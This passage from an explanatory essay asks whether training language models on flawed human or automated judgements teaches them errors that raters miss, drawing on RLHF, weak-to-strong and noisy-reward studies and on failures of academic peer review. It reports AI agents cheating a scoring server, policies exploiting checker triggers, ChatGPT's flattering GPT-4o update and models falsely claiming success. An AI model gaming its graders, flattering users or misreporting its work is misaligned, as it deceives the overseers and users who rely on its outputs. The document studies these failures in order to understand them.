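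Accuracy fell even though choosing the best of twelve replies is mild optimisation, at about 1.6 nats per reply. Both changes were small, however. The method worked less well on commercial models such as GPT-4.5, where the average gain in persuasion was 0.63 points.

The false claims were probably a by-product of selection that favoured replies with more claims. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but became no more persuasive. People didn't seem to mind if some of the claims were wrong, and an error can survive this kind of training as long as it doesn't lower the score.

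Optimising for people's reactions doesn't always make a model more persuasive. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) tested texts from several versions of a small model on 835 people. Training the model to imitate persuasive arguments made its texts more effective. Further training to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments added almost nothing. That stage reused arguments from the same collection and never tested new ones on a judge, so there may have been little left to learn.

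In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) told leading models to persuade people, without any extra training, and compared them with human experts. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 points in text conversations, and the AI models moved opinions 4.6 points further. In a separate test, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

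The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it did no better than coached debaters. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the limits and about 12 with them. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, close to the 15 minutes a Google rater had per task. Checking every claim in 14 minutes would allow 23 seconds per claim without the limits and 70 seconds with them. Shorter outputs might therefore help raters as much as longer deadlines.

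People in these conversations could barely tell when the AI or human they were talking to gave them false information. The share of inaccurate claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up. Paid raters would presumably do better, since these people were there to discuss a political issue and nobody had asked them to check facts, but Hosking's crowdworkers were told to check facts and still missed most of the errors in assertive answers.

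When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decline matters a great deal for elections, but a rater submits a verdict within minutes, and the reward model is trained on it even if the rater would have changed their mind the next day.

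## Experiments that train on weak or noisy judgements

Training can make a model more accurate than the judge it learned from, instead of exploiting the judge's weaknesses. The judge's detection rate then understates what training can achieve. If raters make mistakes at random when they label thousands of trial summaries as complete or incomplete, the mistakes largely average out, as in a majority vote. The model may also have learned more about clinical trials than the raters have, in which case it needs their labels mainly to learn what they want it to look for.

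### A weak model teaches a strong one

At OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this idea with a small model in the rater's place. They trained the small model on correct labels for a task, then had it label new examples, mistakes included. They trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. Finally, they trained the same large model on correct labels to see how well it could do at best. Their measure of success, the performance gap recovered (PGR), compares the three accuracies:

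$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

In one image classification test, the supervisor was right 56.6% of the time, and the student trained on its labels was right 64.2% of the time. When trained on correct labels, the student was right 74.9% of the time. The student trained on the supervisor's labels therefore recovered 7.6 of a possible 18.3 percentage points, a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 41.5%.

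On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a model at roughly the level of GPT-2, which was released four years earlier. The team then changed the training to reward the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor's. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the share of the gap typically recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% of the gap when the supervisor was only a little weaker, but almost none when it was very weak.

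The method did worst on reward modelling, the task closest to RLHF. Students had to predict which of several ChatGPT responses people preferred, and they usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. With a very weak supervisor, a student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it began to copy the supervisor's mistakes. The team could raise the share recovered to 30–40%, partly by stopping training at the best moment, which they needed the correct labels to identify. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also found mathematically that a student's gains depend on the quality of its supervisor and shrink with too much training on the supervisor's labels.

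The "correct" labels for reward modelling were human raters' choices, so a student that recovered the whole gap would still have learned whatever errors those raters shared. Burns and colleagues' result suggests that a reward model can be more accurate than its supervisor on ordinary responses. But they didn't train a policy against any of these reward models, so the result doesn't show that the advantage would remain under optimisation.

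### The same error rate with different errors

In a further experiment, Burns and colleagues kept the supervisor's error rate fixed but changed which examples it got wrong. They used simple classifiers and gave the supervisor only some of the information available to the student, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly. The student did little better than the supervisor. When the team instead made the same number of labels wrong at random, the student became much more accurate than the labels.

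They also made imitation trivial by adding the supervisor's answer to each question the student was given. The average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2% because the student learned to repeat that answer, which was the easiest way to match the labels.

Human raters may be closer to the second case than the small models were. In the main experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, perhaps because their earlier training hadn't taught them what mistakes small models make. But language models train on an enormous amount of human writing, including millions of reviews and arguments, so they should be good at predicting which answers people will find convincing, even before any rater compares their outputs. Burns and colleagues warn that this could make their results too optimistic.

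### AI agents work on the same problem

Jiaxin Wen, who led the 2024 experiment on RLHF with human judges, later worked on the weak-to-strong problem with a team at Anthropic. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an experiment with a half-billion-parameter supervisor and a four-billion-parameter student. The task was to choose the better of two chat responses. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 23%. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days proposing methods, running experiments and sharing their findings. They reached 97%, at a cost of about $18,000.

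Several of the agents' methods treated the supervisor's labels as evidence to weigh. One estimated how often the supervisor was wrong on each kind of example, then combined the supervisor's labels with the student's own predictions from before training, for a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 78%. Another kept only the half of the labels that best matched how the student already grouped the examples internally, for a PGR of 75%.

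However, the agents could send predictions as often as they liked to a server that scored them against the correct labels. The students never trained on those labels, but the agents used the scores to decide which methods to keep. The team acknowledges that this made the test set in effect part of the search. A developer with unreliable raters wouldn't have such a server, because scoring predictions this way requires knowing which answers are right.

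The agents also used the server to cheat. They could work out the correct label by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. On mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the supervisor. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the researchers detected and disqualified such entries.

The gains carried over only partly to new settings. According to Anthropic, the best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on code, about twice the human baseline for code. The second-best recovered 75% on mathematics but made the student worse on code. The researchers also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system and data. It improved the result by half a point, which could have been chance. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of getting judgements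 from the model was too crude, so a better attempt might still work. The 97% result so far covers only one pair of small models on one kind of data, and the supervisor's mistakes were again those of a small model.

### Random errors in the reward

Most of these students learned from fixed labels, not by trial and error as a policy does in RLHF. In mathematics and coding, a policy's reward usually comes from a program that checks its answers, so researchers can corrupt a known share of the program's verdicts and measure the effect on training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in such rewards. The table shows how much accuracy each model lost compared with training on a clean reward. It draws on the survey and two of the experiments it covers, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) and *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement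 Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026).

| Task | Fault in the reward | Type of error | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Verdicts reversed on 40% of questions | Random | 3.8 points |
| Coding | Mostly wrong rejections ($J$ = 0.3) | Random | 4.8 points |
| Coding | Mostly wrong approvals ($J$ = 0.3) | Random | 6.2 points |
| Mathematics | A model's wrong answers in the answer key, 10% of questions | Patterned | 1.5 points |
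| Mathematics | The same, 100% of questions | Patterned | 9.8 points |
| Database queries | Human mistakes in 62% of examples | Patterned | 5–12% |
| Arithmetic | Approval of any answer containing "Certainly" | Patterned | 21.3 points |
| Arithmetic | Approval of any answer containing "python" | Patterned | 85.0 points |

The top row best supports the optimistic reading. In the theory from *Rate or Fate?*, $J$ is the acceptance rate for right answers minus the acceptance rate for wrong ones. Reversing 40% of verdicts gives a $J$ of 0.2, the same as for a judge who catches 30% of errors and wrongly rejects 10% of right answers. The policy's accuracy on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% with a clean reward. When the researchers reversed half the verdicts, which makes $J$ zero, the policy learned nothing, as the theory predicts.

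Wrong verdicts did more harm in other experiments in Gupta and Joshi's survey. A Llama model collapsed when 30% of verdicts were wrong, although the theory predicts only slower learning. In another study, reversing 10% of individual verdicts lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points. In a third, the losses ranged from 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending largely on the model, though an unusual training setup may explain part of this. The coding results also show that wrong approvals do more harm than wrong rejections at the same $J$, which is a problem when raters miss errors more often than they invent them.

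### Ability the model already had

Some models improve even when the rewards carry no information. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on the same 500 problems when trained with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Taken at face value, this would mean that the judge hardly matters.

But the random rewards did little for models from other families and made some of them worse. One explanation is that Qwen had seen the test problems. When given the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a newer set of problems, only correct rewards produced steady gains. Another explanation is that the training algorithm strengthened Qwen's tendency to reason in computer code. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but a random reward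 can't have taught the model any mathematics.

A related claim was that training only on wrong answers worked almost as well as training on right ones. Zhu and Kang checked the supposedly wrong answers and found that at least 16% were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but the key listed only one, and in other cases the checking software rejected a correct answer because its format differed from the key's. After they removed these, training on the remaining wrong answers left the model 9 points less accurate than training on correct ones. That model did about as well as one rewarded only for putting its answer in the required box, so it had probably learned little beyond the format.

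These results make the top row of the table less impressive. A model that goes from 5% to 72% while 40% of the verdicts are wrong could probably solve many of the problems before training. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a model from the Qwen family.

Burns and colleagues hoped to bring out ability a model already has, which is still useful. A model that can already follow the patient numbers through a trial report may need only rough feedback to start mentioning the eleven missing patients. The same feedback is much less likely to teach that skill to a model that lacks it.

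### Errors that a model can learn to use

Egashira and colleagues trained models to do arithmetic with decimals, so that they could check every answer while the models learned from a checker with a known fault. Random errors in 20% or 50% of the affected verdicts slowed learning but had little effect on final performance. A checker that rejected every correct answer written in English had a similar effect. One model switched to Chinese, the other learned to confuse the software that identified the language, and both went on to improve at arithmetic.

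Wrong approvals that followed a pattern did far more damage. When the checker approved anything containing the word "Certainly", the policy began its answers with that word and mostly kept its correct working. But every answer then earned full marks, so the reward gave no signal for improving. When the word was "python", the policy started writing computer code and making up its output. Accuracy fell to almost zero, compared with about 86% under a perfect checker.

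The outcome depended on how often the policy used the trigger at the start and on whether answers that contained it tended to be right. The checker's initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. In one comparison, the policy stopped improving early when the checker approved wrong answers close to the right one. Egashira and colleagues then had the checker approve only near misses that were too high, or only those that were too low. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, yet the policy ended up worse, probably because it learned to err in that direction.

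Raters who like an assertive tone are a milder version of the "Certainly" checker, because they prefer such answers on average but don't approve every one. This difference matters because in the arithmetic experiments, the model never learned to use a trigger that worked only half the time. AI judges can have subtler biases too. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers planted eight biases in AI judges, and models learned to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 training steps.

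A judge's accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether training on its verdicts will improve a policy. In another result from the survey, AI judges that were right 81% of the time or less left a policy worse than before training, and only judges that were right at least 92% of the time improved it. Yet the Qwen policy improved enormously with 40% of verdicts reversed at random, which amounts to a judge that is right 60% of the time. The models and tasks differed, but the random reversals were also mistakes that a policy couldn't learn to cause.

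Occasional reliable feedback can help. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with a perfect one on every tenth training step, and policies that had levelled off early mostly recovered. Preventing the "python" collapse took a perfect checker on every second step. In most cases the policy kept producing the trigger but combined it with correct working. A developer might do the equivalent by having experts check a tenth of the training data. This would be affordable for a chatbot's summaries, but the feedback would not be reliable if the experts shared the raters' blind spots.

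The database experiment uses errors that real people made. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from a widely used dataset that pairs English questions with database queries, and corrected mistakes in 372 of them. They trained five models on each version, and accuracy was 5–12% lower with the uncorrected one. That loss is modest given that 62% of the examples were faulty, which supports the optimistic reading. But the people who made these mistakes wrote their reference answers before training, whereas raters judge what the policy produces, so the policy has many more chances to learn what they overlook.

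The optimistic reading therefore holds under a fairly narrow condition: the model must already be able to produce good answers, and the judge must favour them over bad ones for every kind of output the model can tell apart. Within each kind, the judge can make many mistakes as long as the model can't predict them. In Wen's 2024 experiment, the reward model couldn't favour true answers because it never saw the story, and accuracy rose after Chandna and colleagues fixed this and other faults. Raters who catch missing patients 30% of the time, however the summary is written, could meet the condition, but raters who catch them 60% of the time in clumsy summaries and never in fluent ones would not, even if they also average 30%.

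### Fixed tests in place of raters

Developers can also measure particular failures with fixed tests instead of asking for an opinion on each output. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) took this approach in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They gave each team of five AI agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, up to 48 hours to look for ways to train small open models out of ten failures, including deception, flattery and giving in to disguised harmful requests.

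For every failure, the researchers chose three to five benchmarks and measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed. They combined the results with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would score 40%, compared with 57% under an ordinary average. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

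The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. They also worked on larger models and, in almost every case, in open-ended conversations designed to provoke the failure. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the gains didn't generalise. Each benchmark presumably has its own gaps, and a method that improves several benchmarks at once is less likely to depend on the gaps in any one. A varied group of raters may offer similar protection, as long as they don't all overlook the same things.

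For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each spent up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The conditions weren't equal, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method came from about 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison either. They also found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs, such as resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, and excluded those runs.

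This is good evidence that training can work well without human judgement of each output, but people still had to decide what to measure, and AI graders scored some of the tests. The evidence also concerns failures that researchers already knew how to test for. Bowkis and colleagues are more worried about tasks without such tests. They discuss a proposal to train models on tasks that people can check, in the hope that the good behaviour extends to the rest, but point out that developers would have to predict whether it does because they couldn't measure it. In a chess experiment by Burns and colleagues, models trained on correct solutions to easy puzzles did no better on the hardest puzzles than before training.

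Fixed tests can also miss omissions. Chen and colleagues define hallucination as making claims that a source doesn't support, so a model could score perfectly on their test and still leave out the eleven patients.

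## Observations of academic publishing and released chatbots

Human authors adapt to their judges too. Researchers learn what journals accept, and those who publish most tend to get the jobs and train the students. If this process favours errors that reviewers miss, it would resemble RLHF, but work through careers instead of training steps. Trials that plant errors in manuscripts would then overstate the share of ordinary errors that reviewers catch, because planted errors haven't gone through this selection.

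### Careless labs publish more

Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, simulated 100 labs competing to publish. None of the labs cheats. Each one tests hypotheses, of which one in ten is true, and publishes only positive results. The labs differ in effort $e$, which runs from 1 to 100 and covers everything that makes a study rigorous. A lab's false-positive rate, the chance that it declares a false hypothesis true, is

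$$\alpha = \frac{W}{1 + (1-W)\,e}$$

where $W$ is the lab's power, its chance of recognising a true hypothesis. Labs start with a power of 80% and an effort of 75, which gives a false-positive rate of 5%. But effort takes time. At each step, a lab starts a new study with probability $1 - 0.2\log_{10} e$, so careful labs run fewer studies. The table applies these formulas to three labs with the same power, counting publications per 100 steps.

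| Effort | False-positive rate | True findings | False findings | Share of papers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 5.0 | 2.8 | 36% |
| 15 | 20% | 6.1 | 13.8 | 69% |
| 1 | 67% | 8.0 | 60.0 | 88% |

The least careful lab publishes nearly nine times as many papers as the most careful one. It also publishes more true findings, though a reader would struggle to tell them from the false ones.

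At each step, the simulation also closes an old lab and opens a new one. It picks ten labs at random, and the new lab copies the methods of the one with the best publishing record, with small random changes. Over a million steps, effort falls and false findings come to dominate, even though no lab decides to do worse research.

Smaldino and McElreath then let labs repeat each other's studies, and set the original lab's penalty for a failed replication at 100 times the value of a new finding. Effort still declined, more slowly when half of all studies were replications, but to the same low level. The researchers explain that some careless labs always avoid being caught, and these become the top performers whose methods spread. An RLHF update is less vulnerable to this because it averages over many outputs, so bad outputs that raters miss affect it only in proportion to how often they occur.

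Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, report that a programmer rebuilt the simulation from its published description without looking at the original code. The main result held, but the original program had mistakenly kept using the starting value for each lab's interest in replication instead of the value that evolved. With the mistake fixed, labs first turned almost entirely to careless replications, which were easy to publish, and later went back to careless new research. The error had been in the published paper for more than six years, and Kohrt and colleagues doubt that a simple code review would have caught it.

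A simulation can show only that the argument is consistent. For real-world evidence, Smaldino and McElreath gathered 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering 1960 to 2011. On average, studies had a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this didn't improve even though a widely cited 1962 paper had warned about low power. Selection for publication would explain the lack of progress, but so would tight budgets or poor statistical training. Smaldino and McElreath call the evidence persuasive but not conclusive.

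### Adding reviewers to the simulation

The 2016 simulation has no effective reviewers, since labs can always publish a new positive result. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens, 2019) added reviewers who block each wrong result with a fixed probability, and made labs apply for grants. When funders chose the labs with the most publications, or chose at random, reviewers reduced false findings only if they blocked nearly every wrong result.

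This seems to contradict the threshold model of AI training, in which catching an error 30% of the time can be enough to remove it, but the two cases differ in what happens when an error is caught. Suppose a lab tests a false hypothesis. A careful lab finds nothing and has nothing to publish. A careless lab reports a positive result and gets a paper if the reviewers miss the mistake. If they catch it, the careless lab has no paper, which leaves it no worse off than the careful one. Being caught therefore carries no penalty, so $c$ is zero in the formula $g/(g+c)$, and the threshold is 100%.

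For example, if reviewers block 30% of wrong results, then out of 100 tests, a lab with a 5% false-positive rate publishes about 11 papers and a lab with a 67% rate publishes about 50. If reviewers block 90%, the numbers are about 8 and 14, so the careless lab still publishes more.

RLHF penalizes caught errors more than journals do, so the same detection rate could do more good in training. The advantage shrinks on hard tasks, where an honest attempt also scores badly, much as a study that found nothing does poorly at a journal.

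Very good but imperfect reviewers improved the simulated literature by filtering out many false results, but the labs did not improve and kept producing them. People who read only published papers benefit from that filter, while chatbot users usually get answers that no reviewer has checked.

Smaldino and colleagues had more success when funders rewarded labs for their methods. A lottery that excluded labs with false-positive rates of at least 30% often cut the share of false findings by 60%, compared with a pure lottery or funding based on publications. But funders would have to identify those labs, and the researchers concede that rigour is notoriously difficult to infer.

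### Paper mills

Paper mills cheat by selling authorship of mass-produced papers, often with fabricated data. As businesses, they have a strong incentive to learn what journals let through.

Some authors avoid having to convince a reviewer by finding a cooperative editor. Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*, studied PLOS ONE, a large journal that names the editor who handled each article. They flagged 45 of its 18,329 editors for unusual patterns, such as accepting far more later-retracted articles than chance would explain. These editors had handled 1.3% of the journal's articles but 30.2% of its retracted ones. The comparison is partly circular, since retractions were one reason for flagging them, but 25 of the 45 had also written articles that PLOS ONE retracted. One group of editors sent most of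 their own submissions to each other.

Publishing fraud through a corrupt editor is more like a model tampering with its grader than a model learning what its grader overlooks. Retracted papers that such editors handled therefore provide little evidence of how often an honest reviewer misses fraud.

Most suspected mill papers come to light because somebody notices something odd in them, such as a duplicated image. *Opening Pandora's box* (Pirelli, 2026) describes a way to find papers that look normal. Pirelli collected more than 4,000 titles and topics that sellers had advertised on over 200 social media channels, searched for them in the proceedings of conferences run by IEEE, a professional body for engineers, and found 2,062 matching papers in 366 proceedings. At one conference, they made up 23.51% of the papers. An advertisement doesn't prove that the data are false, because a seller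 may offer authorship of a real study. But whoever reviewed these papers let them through, and the evidence against them came from outside the text.

The problem also seems to be growing quickly. The New York Times (2025) reported Richardson and colleagues' estimate that the yearly number of suspicious papers doubles every 1.5 years, while the total doubles every 15. At those rates, suspicious papers would multiply sixteenfold in six years while the literature grew by about a third. Suspected paper mill articles have been doubling more than twice as fast as retractions and other corrections, according to Retraction Watch's *Fighting coordinated publication fraud is like ‘emptying an overflowing bathtub’* (2025).

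None of these figures gives a detection rate, because nobody knows how many fraudulent manuscripts journals receive. Richardson's team had a collection of 32,786 suspected mill papers, and their statistical model suggests that the true number may be 100 times what researchers have identified. *A call for research to address the threat of paper mills* cites an estimate that mills produced between 2% and 46% of the manuscripts journals received from 2019 to 2021. Reviewers may be missing most mill manuscripts if the true share was 2%, but they must be stopping a great many if it was 46%.

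### Invented references

References to papers that don't exist are easier to study, because anyone can look for the paper. They have become common since authors began writing with chatbots.

NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions in 2025, or 24.5%, after three to five experts had reviewed each one. GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 of the accepted papers and found 100 invented references in 53 of them. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) classifies 66 of these references as complete inventions. One listed its authors as John Smith and Jane Doe, and another as "Firstname Lastname and Others".

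For *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) searched 17,842 papers from three leading language-processing conferences for suspicious references, which they checked by hand.

| Conferences | Papers with an invented reference, 2024 | Papers with an invented reference, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| NAACL | 2 (0.1%) | 35 (1.8%) |
| ACL | 7 (0.3%) | 86 (1.9%) |
| EMNLP | 11 (0.4%) | 154 (3.7%) |
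| All three | 20 (0.3%) | 275 (2.6%) |

At EMNLP 2025, 105 of the 154 papers were in the main conference or in Findings, its second tier. The true numbers are probably higher, because Sakai and colleagues checked only references that seemed to point to certain databases and gave authors the benefit of the doubt. Smaller fields show the same trend. At SIGCSE TS, a conference on teaching computing, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings and 17 in 2026.

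Most of this increase must have come from authors submitting many more papers with invented references, rather than from worse reviewing. Even if the language-processing reviewers had stopped half of these papers in 2024 and none in 2025, the share of accepted papers with an invented reference would only have doubled, but it rose more than ninefold.

Counts of accepted papers with invented references can't show how many such papers reviewers rejected. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, come closer to a detection rate by following papers through publication. They traced 2,241 biology preprints containing references they couldn't match to any real paper, and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions. Reviewers, editors and authors all had a chance to remove them, and together they removed about 15%.

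That figure only approximates the reviewers' detection rate. It leaves out preprints that no journal published, including any that reviewers rejected because of their references. It also counts references that authors corrected on their own as if reviewers had caught them. Zhao and colleagues estimate the number of invented references from the rise in unmatched titles since chatbots appeared, so they can't be sure whether any particular reference was invented.

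Still, hardly anyone removed these errors, even though they are easy to check. Reviewers probably weren't looking for them, because human authors misquote titles and dates but have seldom had a reason to cite a paper that doesn't exist. This fits the warning from Bowkis and colleagues about mistakes that people don't think to look for.

The evidence from invented references doesn't fit the stronger claim that the errors had adapted to reviewers. Ansari says these references combined several deception strategies, such as a plausible title and a working link to an unrelated paper, and argues that this explains how they got past reviewers. But Ansari examined only references that had got past reviewers, with none that reviewers had caught for comparison. Some listed placeholder authors, which suggests that a reference didn't need to be very deceptive to get through.

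Checking whether a cited paper exists may become harder. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of titles that appear in Google Scholar only because other papers cite them. A reviewer who searches for such a title will find an entry and may conclude that the paper is real.

Shah (2026), in *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs*, lists 20 submissions to ICLR 2027, a major machine-learning conference, that contain leftover placeholders or admit that some of their results aren't real. One says beneath its tables that "all values are simulated placeholder results". Shah doesn't claim that the authors used AI or meant to mislead anyone, and the conference hadn't accepted these papers. The submissions could make a useful natural experiment, because their errors are on record regardless of which papers the reviewers approve. Publishing the list may have spoiled the experiment, since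 reviewers can read it.

### Papers that AI systems write

In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI submitted three papers written by its AI Scientist system to a workshop at ICLR. The organisers had agreed to the test, and reviewers knew that some submissions might come from an AI but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, high enough for acceptance, while the other two scored too low. Sakana withdrew the successful paper as planned.

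The standard for acceptance was fairly low. Sakana noted that workshops accept 60–70% of submissions, compared with 20–30% at the main conferences, and judged that none of its three papers was good enough for the main conference. Sakana's staff had also picked the three from a larger number that the system wrote, which is a mild form of selection for looking good to a reviewer. When they reread the accepted paper, they found mistakes, including a reference that credited a well-known method to the wrong people. All three reviewers had recommended the paper, but one paper is too few to tell whether reviewers miss more errors in AI writing than in human writing.

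Sakana's system wasn't trained on the reviewers' scores, but in 2024 Yixuan Weng and colleagues built one that was trained on predicted scores. They first trained a model, CycleReviewer, on real conference reviews to predict the scores a paper would get. They then used it to train a second model, CycleResearcher, to write papers. CycleResearcher wrote several versions of a paper, CycleReviewer scored them, and training made CycleResearcher more likely to write papers like the higher-scoring ones. This is the same as RLHF in most respects, with reviewers in place of raters.

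CycleResearcher's papers reached an average predicted score of 5.36, compared with 5.24 for human preprints and 5.69 for accepted papers. But the score came from CycleReviewer, the model that CycleResearcher was trained against. In Gao's experiments, the score used in training kept rising after true quality had begun to fall, so a high score here can't show that the papers were good. A score predictor also has access only to the manuscript. If a trial report leaves out eleven patients and never mentions them, the predictor can't recover the missing data, however well it predicts reviewers' scores.

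A proper test would have the system write papers before and after training, with no errors planted in them. Reviewers would assess both sets, and specialists would rerun the experiments to find out which errors the reviewers had missed. This would repeat Wen's experiment with peer reviewers in place of raters, and it would cost much more.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI changed the rewards it used to train GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and had to undo the change within days. It published two accounts of what happened, on 29 April and 2 May.

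The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. ChatGPT began to flatter people and, according to OpenAI, also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday, OpenAI edited the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI first blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, then gave a more specific explanation. It trains its models on several reward signals and decides how much weight to give each one. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believed that its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

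Changing how much each signal counts toward the reward can reverse what training encourages, even if every judgment stays the same. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower on the main signal and 3 points higher on user feedback. Flattery then lowers the overall reward by 0.6 points if user feedback makes up 10% of it, but raises it by 0.2 points if user feedback makes up 30%.

Users and paid raters judge differently. Someone who asks ChatGPT whether to quit their job may enjoy being told that the plan is brilliant, while a rater comparing two replies to a stranger has less reason to prefer the flattering one. Raters also have guidelines, while users can click whatever they like or nothing at all. But users know things that raters don't, such as whether the code ran. OpenAI didn't say whether paid raters supplied the main signal, so we can't conclude that raters had been preventing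 the flattery.

Before its release, the update did well in OpenAI's automatic tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style and didn't specifically report flattery. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured flattery. OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

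The trial with users was a poor check on this update because it measured whether users liked the answers, and the new reward already favoured answers that users liked. If people enjoy flattery, flattering answers raise both the reward and the trial score. The expert testers were the ones who noticed something, and they were the only judges whose approval the new reward hadn't directly favoured.

We can't be sure how much of the flattery came from the new signal. The same update changed how ChatGPT used its memory of earlier conversations and added more recent data. OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they may have caused the problem. It called this an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that removed the changes one at a time. Controlled studies with simulated users are better evidence that training on user feedback can cause this kind of behaviour.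 The GPT-4o update shows that a leading developer can release such a model even after testing it.

The problem also took only a few days to find, because users easily notice flattery, as they do advice to put glue on pizza. An update that made ChatGPT leave dropouts out of its trial summaries more often would presumably have passed the same tests.

### False claims of success

AI developers publish system cards, reports on how a new model behaved in testing, and some include how often the model claims to have done something it hasn't. In August 2025 OpenAI reported signs of deception in 2.1% of GPT-5's reasoning responses to ordinary ChatGPT requests, down from 4.8% for an earlier model, o3. An automatic monitor found these cases by checking the models' written reasoning, so it would have missed any false claim that the reasoning didn't reveal.

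Bowkis and colleagues cite far higher rates for impossible coding tasks, with attempted cheating at 45% and false reports of success at 29%. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, whose rates may differ. Bowkis and colleagues say such behaviour appears to get worse as tasks get harder. They list convincing but false mathematical proofs and the overselling of unfinished work as related problems in current models.

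We shouldn't read 2.1% and 29% as a trend, because the tests have almost nothing in common. An honest model has to admit failure every time it is given an impossible task, whereas most ordinary requests give it no reason to lie. If one request in fifty were impossible and a model falsely claimed success on 29% of those, these false claims would appear in about 0.6% of all its responses. The 45% and the 29% aren't comparable either, because trying to cheat a test is different from lying about the result.

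These rates also don't show what causes the behaviour. A judge who rewards claims of success without checking them would produce it, but training on text from the internet might too, because people rarely post code with a note saying that it doesn't work. To separate the two causes, a developer would have to measure the same model before and after training on human feedback, and again after training with a judge who checks the claims.

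Developers know that any claim to have completed an impossible task is false, so they can count those claims. If a chatbot's summary of a drug trial leaves out eleven patients and the user doesn't notice, the omission goes uncounted.
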